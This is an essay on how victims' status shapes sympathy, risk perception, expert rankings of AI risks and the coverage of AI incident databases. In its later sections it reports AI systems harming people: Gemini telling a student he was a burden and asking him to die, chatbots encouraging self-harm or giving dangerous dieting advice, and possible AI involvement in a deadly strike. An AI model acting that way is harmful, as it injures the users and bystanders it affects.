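Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a blog post on statistical methods in psychology, argues that the method can shrink real effects twice. Models that allow for an effect usually start by treating small effects as more likely than large ones, and the method then averages their estimate with that of models that fix the effect at exactly zero. In the post's illustration, a true effect of .20 comes out as .05. An average near zero can also hide effects that help some victims and hurt others, and the 41 comparisons varied more than chance would produce.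 These are good reasons not to treat .002 as precise, but the three studies best able to detect a small effect found almost nothing even without a correction. One of them had 12,802 participants and an r of .004.

FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the original experiments, published by Maier and colleagues in 2024, and classes it as failed. Whether the victim was identifiable explained essentially none of the variation in people's responses (at most about 0.3 percent), compared with 6 percent in the original experiment. That rules out an effect near the original size, but it doesn't quite rule out the 2016 average, an r of .05, which corresponds to about 0.25 percent of the variation.

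FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect* lists a failed replication, also from 2024, of Kogut and Ritov's work. The researchers recruited 2,003 Americans online, kept 1,835 after exclusions, and asked how much of an imaginary five dollars they would give to sick children. The average was about three dollars whether there was one child or eight, and whether or not participants saw names and photographs. The five-dollar limit may have hidden some differences, because many people offered the full amount. The money was also hypothetical, though it was in the original version of that experiment too.

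The identifiable victim effect is therefore small at best, and may not exist outside a few special conditions. In the 2016 meta-analysis, r was .10 for a single identified victim and slightly negative for an identified group, so an appeal with one photographed child might still raise a little more money. Those figures aren't corrected for publication bias. The replications didn't repeat the Habitat for Humanity test, where the family stayed anonymous and only the timing of its selection changed.

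People did respond to Baby Jessica, but perhaps not because of her name and face. The news media closely followed her two-day rescue, so a very large number of people knew she needed help. The failed replications also count against the common explanation that harms such as wrongly stopped benefits get little sympathy because people can feel for a named individual but not for a statistic. Lack of news coverage may be a better explanation, since people can't sympathize with households they have never heard of.

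### Victims from the donor's own group

The replication that found no benefit from identifying a child did find an effect of nationality. Some participants read that the children were American and others that they were Russian, with matching names. People offered about 0.24 standard deviations less for the Russian children (a standard deviation measures how widely answers typically spread around the average). That is equivalent to an r of roughly .12, more than twice the average identifiable victim effect before any correction.

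General research on charity also finds that group membership matters. *Social Identification and Charitable Giving* (Chapman, Spence and colleagues, 2025) combined 109 results from 89,570 participants over 40 years. The overall correlation between giving and identifying with someone involved in the donation was .29. Most of that doesn't concern whether people help some victims less than others, because it includes identification with the fundraiser or other donors, and how strongly people identify with a group. A person who feels devoted to a hospice probably gives it more money, but may feel devoted partly because they have given.

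Sharing a group with the recipient had a correlation of .15 with giving. In the charity example, about 575 of the 1,000 donors would come from the half who shared a group with the recipient and 425 from the half who didn't. That difference of 150 donors is three times the one for identifiable victims in 2016. It could matter a great deal to a charity that helps an unpopular group. But many people still give to outsiders, and whether donor and recipient share a group explains only about 2 percent of the variation in giving.

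Chapman and colleagues found a weaker relationship when researchers recorded actual donations (r = .20) than when people reported their own giving (r = .33). Both figures cover all kinds of identification, so they don't show how much the .15 would change if actual donations were measured, though it may well shrink. The relationship was also much weaker for gifts made directly to individuals (.04) than for gifts through charities (.34), which is odd if group loyalty works mainly through sympathy for the person in need.

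Survey correlations can be much larger than experimental effects. Hornsey, Spence and Chapman report a correlation of .42 with giving when researchers measured people's opinions of a charity's effectiveness, but only .03 when experimenters changed the effectiveness themselves. Experiments that randomly assign the victim's group therefore deserve more weight than surveys of how donors feel.

*Factors impacting effective altruism* (Chan and Feldman, 2025), which had 1,403 participants across several experiments, asked Americans to divide money between a charity helping children in their own country and an equally efficient one helping children abroad. Participants favored the domestic charity by about half a standard deviation. Feldman also worked on both failed replications of the identifiable victim effect, which used similar online samples, so it's hard to blame those failures on a research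 group that can't detect effects or a participant pool that doesn't show them. But participants dividing money between two charities can compare them, which probably produces a bigger gap than showing each person only one victim. The half standard deviation therefore isn't directly comparable with the results for the Russian children.

A preference for compatriots doesn't have to involve status. Chan and Feldman cite an experiment in which people were willing to give about 30 percent more to flood victims in their own country than to those in a fictional one. A fictional country has no poverty, history or reputation for people to look down on, so the gap looks like loyalty to one's own group. Donors in a low-status country might show the same loyalty. This interpretation fits Fetzer and Garg's finding that media in different countries favor different foreigners.

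### Flood victims at home and abroad

Changing a victim's nationality usually changes their apparent race and wealth too. Charnysh, Kalow and colleagues (2026), in *Race, nationality, and partisanship shape U.S. public support for climate disaster aid*, designed two experiments to separate these factors. Participants read about a family who had lost their home in a flood. The text placed the family either in the United States or abroad, and an artist's drawing showed them as either white or Black. Each participant saw one of the four combinations, chosen at random. Every version described a low-income neighborhood in a poor community, so that participants wouldn't infer greater need from the family's race or country.

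The first experiment, in August 2023, had 5,005 participants and used Brazil as the foreign country. The second, in February 2024, had 2,506 participants and used South Africa. The researchers chose these countries partly because a flood victim in either could plausibly be Black or white. Participants said how much aid the US government should give to families like this one, from $0 to $100 per American taxpayer, and answered two other questions about government aid. They also said how much of an imaginary $100 they would donate themselves, and whether they would welcome the victims into their neighborhood.

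Nationality had a large effect. In both experiments, support for government aid was 0.75 standard deviations lower for foreign families, or about $22 per taxpayer. The average recommendation across all versions was $37. The table shows the drop in dollars for white participants, because the analysis focuses on them.

| White participants | Drop for a family in Brazil | Drop for a family in South Africa |
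|---|---:|---:|
| All | $22 | $22 |
| Republicans | $25 | $31 |
| Democrats | $19 | $17 |

The gap in personal help was much smaller, at 0.22 standard deviations for Brazil and 0.27 for South Africa. Those are equivalent to correlations of roughly .11 and .13, close to the result for the Russian children and to Chapman and colleagues' .15. The difference between public and private help makes sense because someone can care equally about two families and still think the US government owes more to the one in Florida, so much of the $22 may reflect beliefs about what governments are for.

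Race mattered much less. White participants recommended slightly less government aid for Black American families than for white ones, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. For foreign families, the difference was close to zero. Only white Republicans showed a clear gap, recommending about $6 less per taxpayer for Black American families than for white ones. White Democrats tended the other way. An average over both parties can therefore hide a racial gap that would matter where one party makes the decisions.

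The restriction to white participants limits these conclusions. Charnysh and colleagues chose it because earlier theories mostly concern white Americans' attitudes and because white Americans have the most influence on policy. The sample also had too few Black and other non-white participants for a reliable separate analysis. The few Black participants showed a similar preference for American victims. Their response to the victims' race was the opposite of white participants', but the result was too uncertain to support a conclusion. The whole sample was also more educated and more Democratic than the country, so the study may understate the average effects of race and nationality nationwide.

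The experiments don't settle whether the foreign families lost support because of low status or just because they were foreign, since they included no flooded family in a country like Norway or Japan for comparison. White participants felt less close to foreign families, and also less close to Black families than to white ones, but this doesn't show that they ranked those families lower. White Republicans were also more likely to think that foreign communities would misuse the aid, which suggests that suspicion played some part. Because every family was poor, the experiments can't show whether rich victims would have received more sympathy.

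Experiments about flood victims may understate how much group membership matters for other harms, because few people blame a family for the weather. Small and colleagues describe a study in which participants decided whether people with AIDS deserved subsidized treatment. When a second task kept them from thinking carefully, liberals and conservatives alike gave less to patients they considered responsible for their infection. Without the distraction, only liberals treated both kinds of patient equally. People who lose welfare payments because a program wrongly flags them for fraud may be blamed in a similar way, since the error itself makes them look guilty. The flood experiments can't show how much less help they would receive as a result.

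### Donors and institutions

A donation task measures what one person does with a few dollars, usually within minutes of reading a page. A research funder or regulator decides as a group, over months, with budgets, legal duties and staff who have seen many similar cases. Those procedures might cancel out individual sympathies, or they might turn them into absolute rules. For instance, a donor might give a few dollars more to people in their own country, while a national agency may have a legal duty only to its own residents.

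Professional training doesn't necessarily stop people from treating one victim differently from many. Kogut and Ritov cite a study in which physicians were more likely to order an additional test when considering an individual patient than when considering a group of such patients. The study concerns the number of patients, not their status, and the physicians' decision was very different from a committee's decision about how to divide a research budget.

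Named victims may have a political effect even if their effect in the laboratory is weak. In an experiment everyone reads the appeal, so a name and photograph can only change how people respond to it. In politics they may determine whether anyone hears of the harm at all. A reporter needs someone to interview, and a court usually needs a plaintiff. Families who blame a chatbot for a relative's death can testify to a legislature, but someone who never learns that software rejected their application can't. The US laws named after crime victims suggest that legislators find individual cases useful, although those laws might have passed under other names.

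## Who judges which risks are serious

Editors and donors react to particular victims, but experts, officials and voters also judge kinds of harm, such as nuclear waste or faulty fraud-detection software. If some groups see less danger than others do, and their members hold most of the seats on advisory panels, a panel could underrate a harm even if nobody on it thinks less of the victims.

### The white male effect

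In the winter of 1992–93, interviewers telephoned 1,512 Americans and asked them to rate the health risk that each of 25 hazards posed to the American public, from 1 (almost no risk) to 4 (high risk). The hazards included smoking, street drugs, nuclear power, radon and storms. Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994), in *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, found that white men rated the hazards about 2.8 on average, white women and nonwhite men 3.1, and nonwhite women 3.3. White men's ratings differed significantly from white women's on all 25 hazards and from nonwhite men's on 20. Researchers call this pattern the white male effect.

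Nonwhite men and women differed significantly on only one hazard, stress. Flynn and colleagues took this as evidence against biological explanations, since anything innate that makes women more cautious should affect women of every race. But only 97 nonwhite men and 117 nonwhite women took part, so the survey could easily have missed a modest difference. Their averages were about 0.2 points apart, not much less than the 0.3 points between white men and white women.

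A minority of white men produced much of the effect. Flynn and colleagues removed the white men with the lowest ratings, one at a time, until the rest had the same average as everyone else. They had to remove 246 of 616, or 40 percent, though *Gender, race, and perceived risk*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, gives the share as 30 percent. Removing the lowest scores always raises the average of the rest, so this procedure would find such a minority in any group with a low average. More informatively, only 124 of the 873 women and nonwhite men, about 14 percent, gave ratings as low as those 246 men did. Very low ratings were nearly three times as common among white men, but most white men didn't give them.

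The 246 men were richer, better educated and more conservative than the rest of the sample. About 48 percent of them trusted government and industry to manage the risks of technology, compared with 31 percent of everyone else. Half of them opposed giving local residents the power to close a badly run nuclear plant, compared with a quarter of the others. Income, education and politics don't explain the white male effect. When Flynn and colleagues adjusted for these and several other factors, the standardized coefficient linking being a white man to giving low risk ratings fell only from .33 to .31.

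White men again differed from everyone else in a second national survey, but Finucane, Slovic and colleagues (2000) concluded that the distinction was more complex than it had first seemed. The survey sampled 1,204 adults, with extra Black, Hispanic and Asian respondents, according to its archive record, *Sociopolitical Determinants of Perceived Risk, 1998* (Slovic, 2013). Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2005) report in *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* that Asian men judged some risks much as white men did. The first survey could not have shown this because it had only eight Asian men and combined them with other nonwhite men.

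### Power, exposure and identity

Flynn and colleagues suggested that white men see less risk because they create, control and benefit from so much of it, while other people have less power and live with more of the danger. Some of their data fit this explanation. About 45 percent of white respondents agreed that there were serious environmental health problems where they lived, and the figure for nonwhite respondents was about 20 points higher. But respondents rated risks to the whole American public, so living with more danger could affect their ratings only if they judged the country partly by their own neighborhood. Flynn and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't fully test their explanation.

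Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004) examined whether feeling vulnerable and unfairly treated explains the pattern. This explains part of it, but Kahan and colleagues point out that race and gender still predicted people's ratings after the researchers accounted for those feelings.

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) proposed a rival explanation in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*. They argue that people dismiss claims of danger that threaten activities on which their group's standing depends. A man who takes pride in industry and in the authorities who run it has a reason to doubt that industry is poisoning anyone. In 2004 they surveyed 1,844 adults, using 32 statements to measure whether people favored hierarchy or equality and whether they put the individual or the community first. The table shows average concern about nuclear power, global warming and pollution among people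 with opposite worldviews. Higher scores mean more concern.

| | Hierarchical and individualist | Egalitarian and community-minded |
|---|---:|---:|
| White men | 2.61 | 3.23 |
| White women | 2.90 | 3.35 |
| Black men | 3.21 | 3.38 |
| Black women | 3.31 | 3.34 |

The four egalitarian groups were about equally concerned, while hierarchical white men were far less concerned than anyone else. About 49 percent of white men held the hierarchical and individualist worldview, compared with 8 percent of Black men. Once Kahan and colleagues adjusted for worldview, race no longer predicted concern about the environment. A gender gap remained, but it nearly disappeared when they treated hierarchical white men as a separate group.

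Kahan and colleagues' explanation also predicts that different people will worry when a different identity is at stake. They expected women with hierarchical views to be the most likely to believe that abortion endangers women's health, because easy access to abortion seems to devalue motherhood. An explanation based only on power and exposure would not obviously predict this. The 2007 paper reports that worldviews, gender and race combined in ways that suggest people were protecting their identities.

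Two things weaken the case against power and exposure. First, eight percent of the 153 Black men in the survey is only about a dozen people, so the score of 3.21 in the table is very uncertain. Second, worldview is probably the better predictor of how someone will rate an environmental hazard, but it may be partly a result of status. One statement on the hierarchy scale was that the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights, and people who do well under existing arrangements have more reason to agree with it. If status does shape worldview, adjusting for worldview would hide some of the effect of status, just as adjusting for advocacy could in studies of disease coverage.

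### Concern about AI

Views on AI don't closely follow the pattern for environmental risks. In June 2026, 52 percent of US adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 37 percent in 2021. Only 9 percent were more excited than concerned. If people with hierarchical and individualist views dismissed AI's dangers as they dismiss pollution's, Republicans should worry less than Democrats. But the two parties were almost equally concerned in 2025, at 50 and 51 percent, and Republicans had tended to be more concerned in earlier years, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Perhaps neither party yet sees AI as part of its identity. That explanation would be consistent with the theory, but it would also mean the theory can't predict much about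 AI.

Studies of attitudes toward AI often find a gender gap. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), a US study of the metaphors people use for AI, women trusted AI less than men did and were less willing to adopt it. But nonwhite participants, especially Black participants, trusted AI more than white participants did. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) calls race an inconsistent predictor of how people respond to AI, citing, for example, a survey in which Black and white respondents did not differ in their trust of predictive policing.

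A University of Michigan team led by Oliver Haimson surveyed 742 US residents, according to Thumbwind's *AI Attitudes Study Shows Stark Divide Among Marginalized Groups* (2025). Nonbinary, transgender and disabled people had more negative views of AI than other participants did. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (2025), Haimson attributes this wariness to experience with systems that misidentify, exclude or harm people because of their gender or disability. This exposure explanation doesn't easily account for the greater trust among Black participants, since AI systems have also often performed badly for nonwhite users. Black participants in the Michigan study also had more positive attitudes, according to OwnYourAI's summary, *AI Attitudes Among Marginalized Populations in the U.S*.

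Someone may trust a chatbot and still regard a discriminatory hiring program as a serious danger, so questions about particular risks are more useful for studying priorities than questions about trust in AI. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), women made up 57 percent of the people who named mental health as a risk of AI and 54 percent of those who named job losses. But they made up only 46 percent of those who named bias, even though AI bias often affects women. Knowledge may be part of the reason, since men were also the majority of respondents who could explain AI in detail. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) surveyed 139 students and found that computer science students were more aware of AI risks than students outside computing and data science. It found no gender difference, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one.

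Most of these surveys cover only Americans, who seem to be unusually worried. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) report in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew has surveyed.

### How 272 experts ranked AI risks

Public opinion can influence politicians, but companies and regulators often turn to experts to rank risks. Between September and November 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons in between. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm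 to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. "Substantial" harm meant 1 to 99 casualties or a financial loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" harm meant up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths or a loss of at least $100 billion. The scale also defined these levels for eight other kinds of harm, including damage to privacy, civil rights and democracy.

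A risk's severity score is the average level, from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic, weighted by the points. Suppose an expert gives 10 points to negligible harm, 20 to minor, 30 to substantial, 25 to severe and 15 to catastrophic. The score is

0.10 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.15

This scoring treats the step from severe to catastrophic as no bigger than the step from negligible to minor, so it gives catastrophes far less weight than a count of expected deaths would. The table shows the five highest scores if companies and governments take no additional measures against AI risks.

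| Risk | Severity score | Average probability of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Centralization of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth, so the order within the table means little. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Assuming companies and governments took cost-effective precautions, the experts still put five risks above 10 percent, including environmental harm and the combined category of inequality and unemployment. Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures summarize beliefs and aren't calibrated forecasts, and that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be unusually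 worried about them.

The ranking also depended on the question. When all 272 experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27 percent, and centralization of power came second. Overreliance on AI came eighth, but it ranked only 20th by severity score.

The scale itself may rank some groups' harms lower. In the hypothetical welfare case, suppose each of the 1,000 rural households lost $1,000 a month for three months. The total loss of $3 million would count as substantial. It would get the same rating if 1,000 wealthy investors had each lost $3,000, even though they could still buy food. In the scale's column on unequal treatment, apartheid-like conditions count as severe, and only oppression on a global scale counts as catastrophic. Even an expert with no prejudice would therefore have to rate the oppression of a single country's minority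 below catastrophic in that column.

### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

The experts also judged how vulnerable seven kinds of people and organizations were to each risk, and how responsible each group was for addressing it. They rated AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as consumers and employees subject to AI decisions, as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. They rated companies that supply computing power and data among the least vulnerable. They assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. In aviation and medicine, the public is also more exposed than the engineers, but Saeri and colleagues argue that those industries have liability rules and enforcement that AI mostly lacks.

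These categories describe people's relationship to AI, not their wealth, race or nationality, so the results can't show whether the experts thought poor people were more vulnerable than rich ones. One panelist objected that a bank using a biased lending program is in a very different position from the applicant it turns down: "That person is not the AI user." The panelist wanted a separate category for people on the receiving end of a decision. The affected-stakeholder category was meant to include them, but its definition covered anyone "indirectly affected" by AI, which grouped rejected applicants, who are affected directly, with people affected only indirectly.

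Rating industries in broad categories can also hide vulnerable people. The experts rated accommodation, food and other services among the less vulnerable sectors. Another panelist pointed out that this sector includes charities, and that a 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross exposed the data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people, including families separated by war or migration.

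### Would a different panel rank the risks differently?

The experts on the panel came from 37 countries, but mostly from rich regions. Of the 211 whose region Saeri and colleagues list, 91 were from North America and 76 from Europe, or 79 percent together. Three were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. About 68 percent of the experts were men. Nearly 70 percent of those who reported an employer worked at universities or other research organizations, while 5 percent worked in government and 4 percent at leading AI companies. Saeri and colleagues don't report the experts' race.

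An unrepresentative panel can still produce an unbiased ranking. If men and women rate the risks alike, the number of each makes no difference. Even if women rate every risk higher by the same amount, the order stays the same. The white male effect is mostly a difference of this kind, because white men gave lower ratings to all 25 hazards. A panel's makeup can change the ranking only if groups disagree about which risks are more serious.

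Excluding the 14 experts who gave another gender, 72 percent of the panel were men. If the panel had equal numbers of men and women, false information would tie with dangerous capabilities only if women rated it about 0.23 points higher, relative to dangerous capabilities, than men did. This assumes that the same mix of men and women rated each risk. A difference of that size is plausible, so the order of the top five could easily depend on who was on the panel. Moving a risk up from the bottom of the list would take a much larger difference.

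Saeri and colleagues report no ratings by gender, region or employer, so their paper doesn't show whether the panel's background affected its ranking. It may have, since Kahan and colleagues cite studies in which men and women judged risks differently even among scientists who specialize in risk assessment. The study's data are public, and a reanalysis could compare men's and women's ratings if the files link ratings to panelists' backgrounds. First-round ratings would be the better test, because panelists in the minority may have moved toward the majority's answers after seeing them in later rounds. The panel had only two African experts, which is too few for any reanalysis to establish what African experts think.

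Adding more experts from Africa or Latin America would broaden the panel geographically, but it wouldn't necessarily bring in low-status people. Panelists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI risk. A professor in Nairobi could meet that requirement, but someone whose welfare payments were wrongly stopped by a computer program probably couldn't.

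## How harms from AI enter the public record

People who wrongly lose their welfare payments seldom sit on expert panels, but experts could learn about their cases from public records of AI failures. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), two such records, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, accept voluntary reports from anyone and review them before publishing. A third, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, belongs to the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. For *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues merged all three, removed duplicates and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. All three records depend heavily on news reports, so they probably omit harms that never make the news.

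### From event to entry

In November 2024, a 29-year-old graduate student asked Google's Gemini chatbot for help with homework on the problems aging adults face. Gemini called him a burden on society and asked him to die. He told CBS News that the reply had shaken him, and the case is now one of the 9,001.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into a database as a funnel. Someone has to detect the harm and recognize it as an AI failure. A record of it has to survive and reach someone who will report it. Then the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. The student's case passed these steps easily because he knew he was talking to a machine, had its reply on his screen and could describe it in English to a national broadcaster. A household in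 the hypothetical rural district knows only that the money stopped, because the evidence that a program stopped it is in a government file the family has never seen.

A published story enters the AI Incident Database only if someone submits it. By mid-2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, mostly news articles, and 123 named contributors had sent in 84 percent of them. Most contributors submit incidents they come across while reading, and Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that the most prolific are current or former editors of the database. Its coverage therefore depends heavily on what a small group of people read. Every report in it was in English until August 2022, when the editors began accepting reports in 133 languages with the help of machine translation (McGregor and Varela, 2022, *Multilingual Incident Reporting*).

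The OECD's monitor relies on software instead. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (harm occurred), hazards (harm could plausibly occur) and unrelated news. Between 10 and 30 a day become entries. Another model writes each entry's summary and list of affected people from three articles, chosen partly by how highly their outlets rank in their own countries. The entry could easily omit a victim who appears only in a small local paper.

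The number of entries is a poor guide to the number of people harmed. Articles that appear more than four days after an event often end up in a separate entry, so a harm that stays in the news may appear several times. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

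One entry can also cover thousands of people. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many of the children went into foster care. Editors could file the scandal as one incident or as one per family, and it has no clear start or end date. If they filed the 1,000 households in the rural district as one incident, a count of entries would give them together the same weight as the student with the abusive chatbot.

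Mengesha and colleagues think an incident is most likely to enter a database if it is sudden, dramatic and obviously due to AI, and if its victim is an English speaker with money and a willingness to speak out. They describe a harm that would probably stay out: a credit-scoring program in a non-English-speaking country penalizes people from certain postcodes, nobody can afford to sue, no journalist notices, and the lender eventually replaces the program. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, similarly concludes that reporting favors acute events that suit the media or the courts over harms that are private or build up slowly. These are informed judgments, not measurements, and they don't separate the effect of the victim's status from that of the kind of harm, since a rich person penalized by the credit program might not notice either.

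### Which AI risks the news covers

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* collected 31,252 English-language articles on AI that outlets in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model found descriptions of negative effects in 12,385 of them and sorted the effects into seven kinds of risk. The table shows three of these kinds, with the percentage of each country's articles that covered each one. An article could cover more than one kind.

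| | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

The study combines overreliance on AI and loss of human autonomy into one category, which received the least coverage, at about 8 percent in the average country. These percentages don't measure how much harm occurred in each country. South African outlets may write more about inequality and jobs because AI threatens more livelihoods there, or because their readers care more about these subjects.

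The sample also leaves out much of what people read in these countries. It contains nothing in Hindi or Zulu, and the researchers could retrieve only 17.5 percent of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls. They found articles by searching for AI-related terms, some taken from the AI Incident Database. If a local reporter wrote about people whose benefits were stopped but didn't mention an algorithm, the article would be missing from both the sample and the database.

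Left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets sometimes focused on different victims when covering the same kind of risk. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9 percent of those from left-leaning ones. A count of articles about discrimination would combine cases with different victims. Examples from right-leaning outlets include chatbots whose answers were supposedly skewed against conservatives, while those from left-leaning outlets include mortgage programs that turned down applicants of color and the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error.

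Priorities also change over time. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes have taken a growing share of the coverage, some have come and gone, and others have taken a shrinking share. A theme's share can fall even when the number of reports about it rises. For example, a theme that goes from 20 of 100 reports one year to 30 of 300 the next has more reports but half the share.

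The number of reported incidents has risen, but their share of all AI-related news events has remained stable, according to an OECD presentation on the monitor. The increase may therefore reflect wider use of AI and greater interest in it, rather than a greater risk of harm each time someone uses it.

### Africa's share of the records

Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, nearly a fifth of the world's population. *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) reports that between February 2020 and July 2026, African incidents made up an average of about 1.3 percent of those in the OECD's monitor and 4.2 percent of those in the AI Incident Database. The gap resembles the low coverage of African disasters on US television. However, population is a poor baseline for AI harms, because people who never use a chatbot can't get bad advice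 from one, and a government that hasn't automated its welfare system can't wrongly stop payments by algorithm.

Exposure, meaning the opportunities for AI to cause harm, would be a better baseline than population. Suppose, for illustration, that Africa had 6 percent of the world's exposure and that each exposure were equally risky everywhere. The AI Incident Database would then contain about 70 percent of the expected share of African incidents, and the OECD's monitor about 22 percent. If the baseline were Africa's 19 percent share of the world's population, those figures would be only 22 and 7 percent. Africa's real share of exposure would be hard to find, because it would have to include people who never use AI themselves but are targeted with deepfakes or identified by face recognition.

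The same exposure to AI may also carry more risk in Africa. Iradukunda cites research showing that language models tend to be less safe in languages with little training data, including many spoken in Africa. If so, adjusting for exposure alone could make the databases look more complete than they are.

The threefold difference in the two databases' African shares suggests that their methods affect how much of Africa they cover. The AI Incident Database's staff scan African news sources and fact-checking services, while the monitor draws on what the OECD calls reputable international outlets. The AI Incident Database has the higher share but fewer African incidents, because it is much smaller. It had 1,460 incidents by mid-2026 and the monitor had 9,218, so the percentages correspond to roughly 60 and 120 African incidents.

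Most of the African entries concern deepfakes, scams and fraud. Iradukunda attributes this to such harms being easier to discover than harms inside institutions, especially where few people monitor AI. That's plausible, but malicious use also accounts for 43 percent of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected worldwide, so the mix of incidents in Africa may not be very unusual. Neither set of figures can show whether institutional harms are rare or go unnoticed.

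### Which victims appear most often

In *Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time*, Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) used a language model to analyze 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and identified 1,513 harmed subjects. Age and political identity appeared about as often as race and gender. Harm was amplified up to three times for some combinations of identities, namely adolescent girls, lower-class people of color and upper-class political elites.

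The model identified subjects and their characteristics in the reports with 98 percent accuracy, but this figure doesn't measure how well the reports represent the world. As in the example of groups A and B, differences in reporting could produce a threefold gap without any difference in harm.

The likely error differs among the three groups. Political elites have press offices and reporters who already follow them, so someone will probably notice a deepfake of a senator. Harms to them are probably overrepresented, which would make the true amplification smaller than the recorded one. For lower-class people of color, most of the obstacles to entering a database make harms less likely to be recorded. If these harms are underrepresented overall, the true amplification is larger than the recorded one. They might not be underrepresented if journalists and contributors look especially hard for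 cases of racial discrimination, as some do.

The database could overstate the harm that sexual deepfakes do to adolescent girls and understate the harm from chatbots' dangerous dieting advice. Deepfakes that spread through a school leave images and witnesses, and many legislators have taken an interest in them, but a girl who gets such advice from a chatbot may tell nobody.

The results for lower-class people of color are evidence against the strongest version of the status hypothesis, which is that harms to low-status people go unrecorded. These harms could still be recorded less often than equally severe harms to higher-status people, because a group can appear often in a database even when most of the harms to it are missing.

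### The school in Minab

A harm can be widely known while AI's role in it remains unclear. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The US campaign used Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) covers press reports in which US officials blamed the deaths at the school on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

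Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

Whether Minab counts as an AI incident depends partly on the definition. The AI Incident Database covers alleged harms in which "an AI system is implicated", so a credible allegation may be enough. The OECD's definition requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly led to the harm. If officers working from the same outdated intelligence would have chosen the school without any software, AI didn't cause the deaths. A wrong decision about whether to include Minab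 could omit one of the deadliest AI failures so far or blame AI for a human mistake.

Journalists around the world know about the children's deaths, but a military and its contractors hold the evidence about the cause, and they could be blamed for what it shows. The bereaved families live in an enemy country and have too little political influence in the United States to force its release. That may help keep the cause hidden, but the Pentagon might be just as secretive about a strike that killed Americans.

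### Estimating what the records miss

Researchers can sometimes estimate the number of unrecorded cases from the overlap between two lists of recorded cases, a method called capture-recapture. Biologists developed it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one AI database lists 200 incidents, another lists 150, and 60 appear in both. The first database contains 60 of the second one's 150 incidents, or 40 percent. If the second list is a fair sample of all incidents, the first must contain about 40 percent of all of them too. The total is then

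200 × 150 / 60 = 500

Together the databases list 290 different incidents (200 + 150 − 60), so the estimate implies that both missed another 210.

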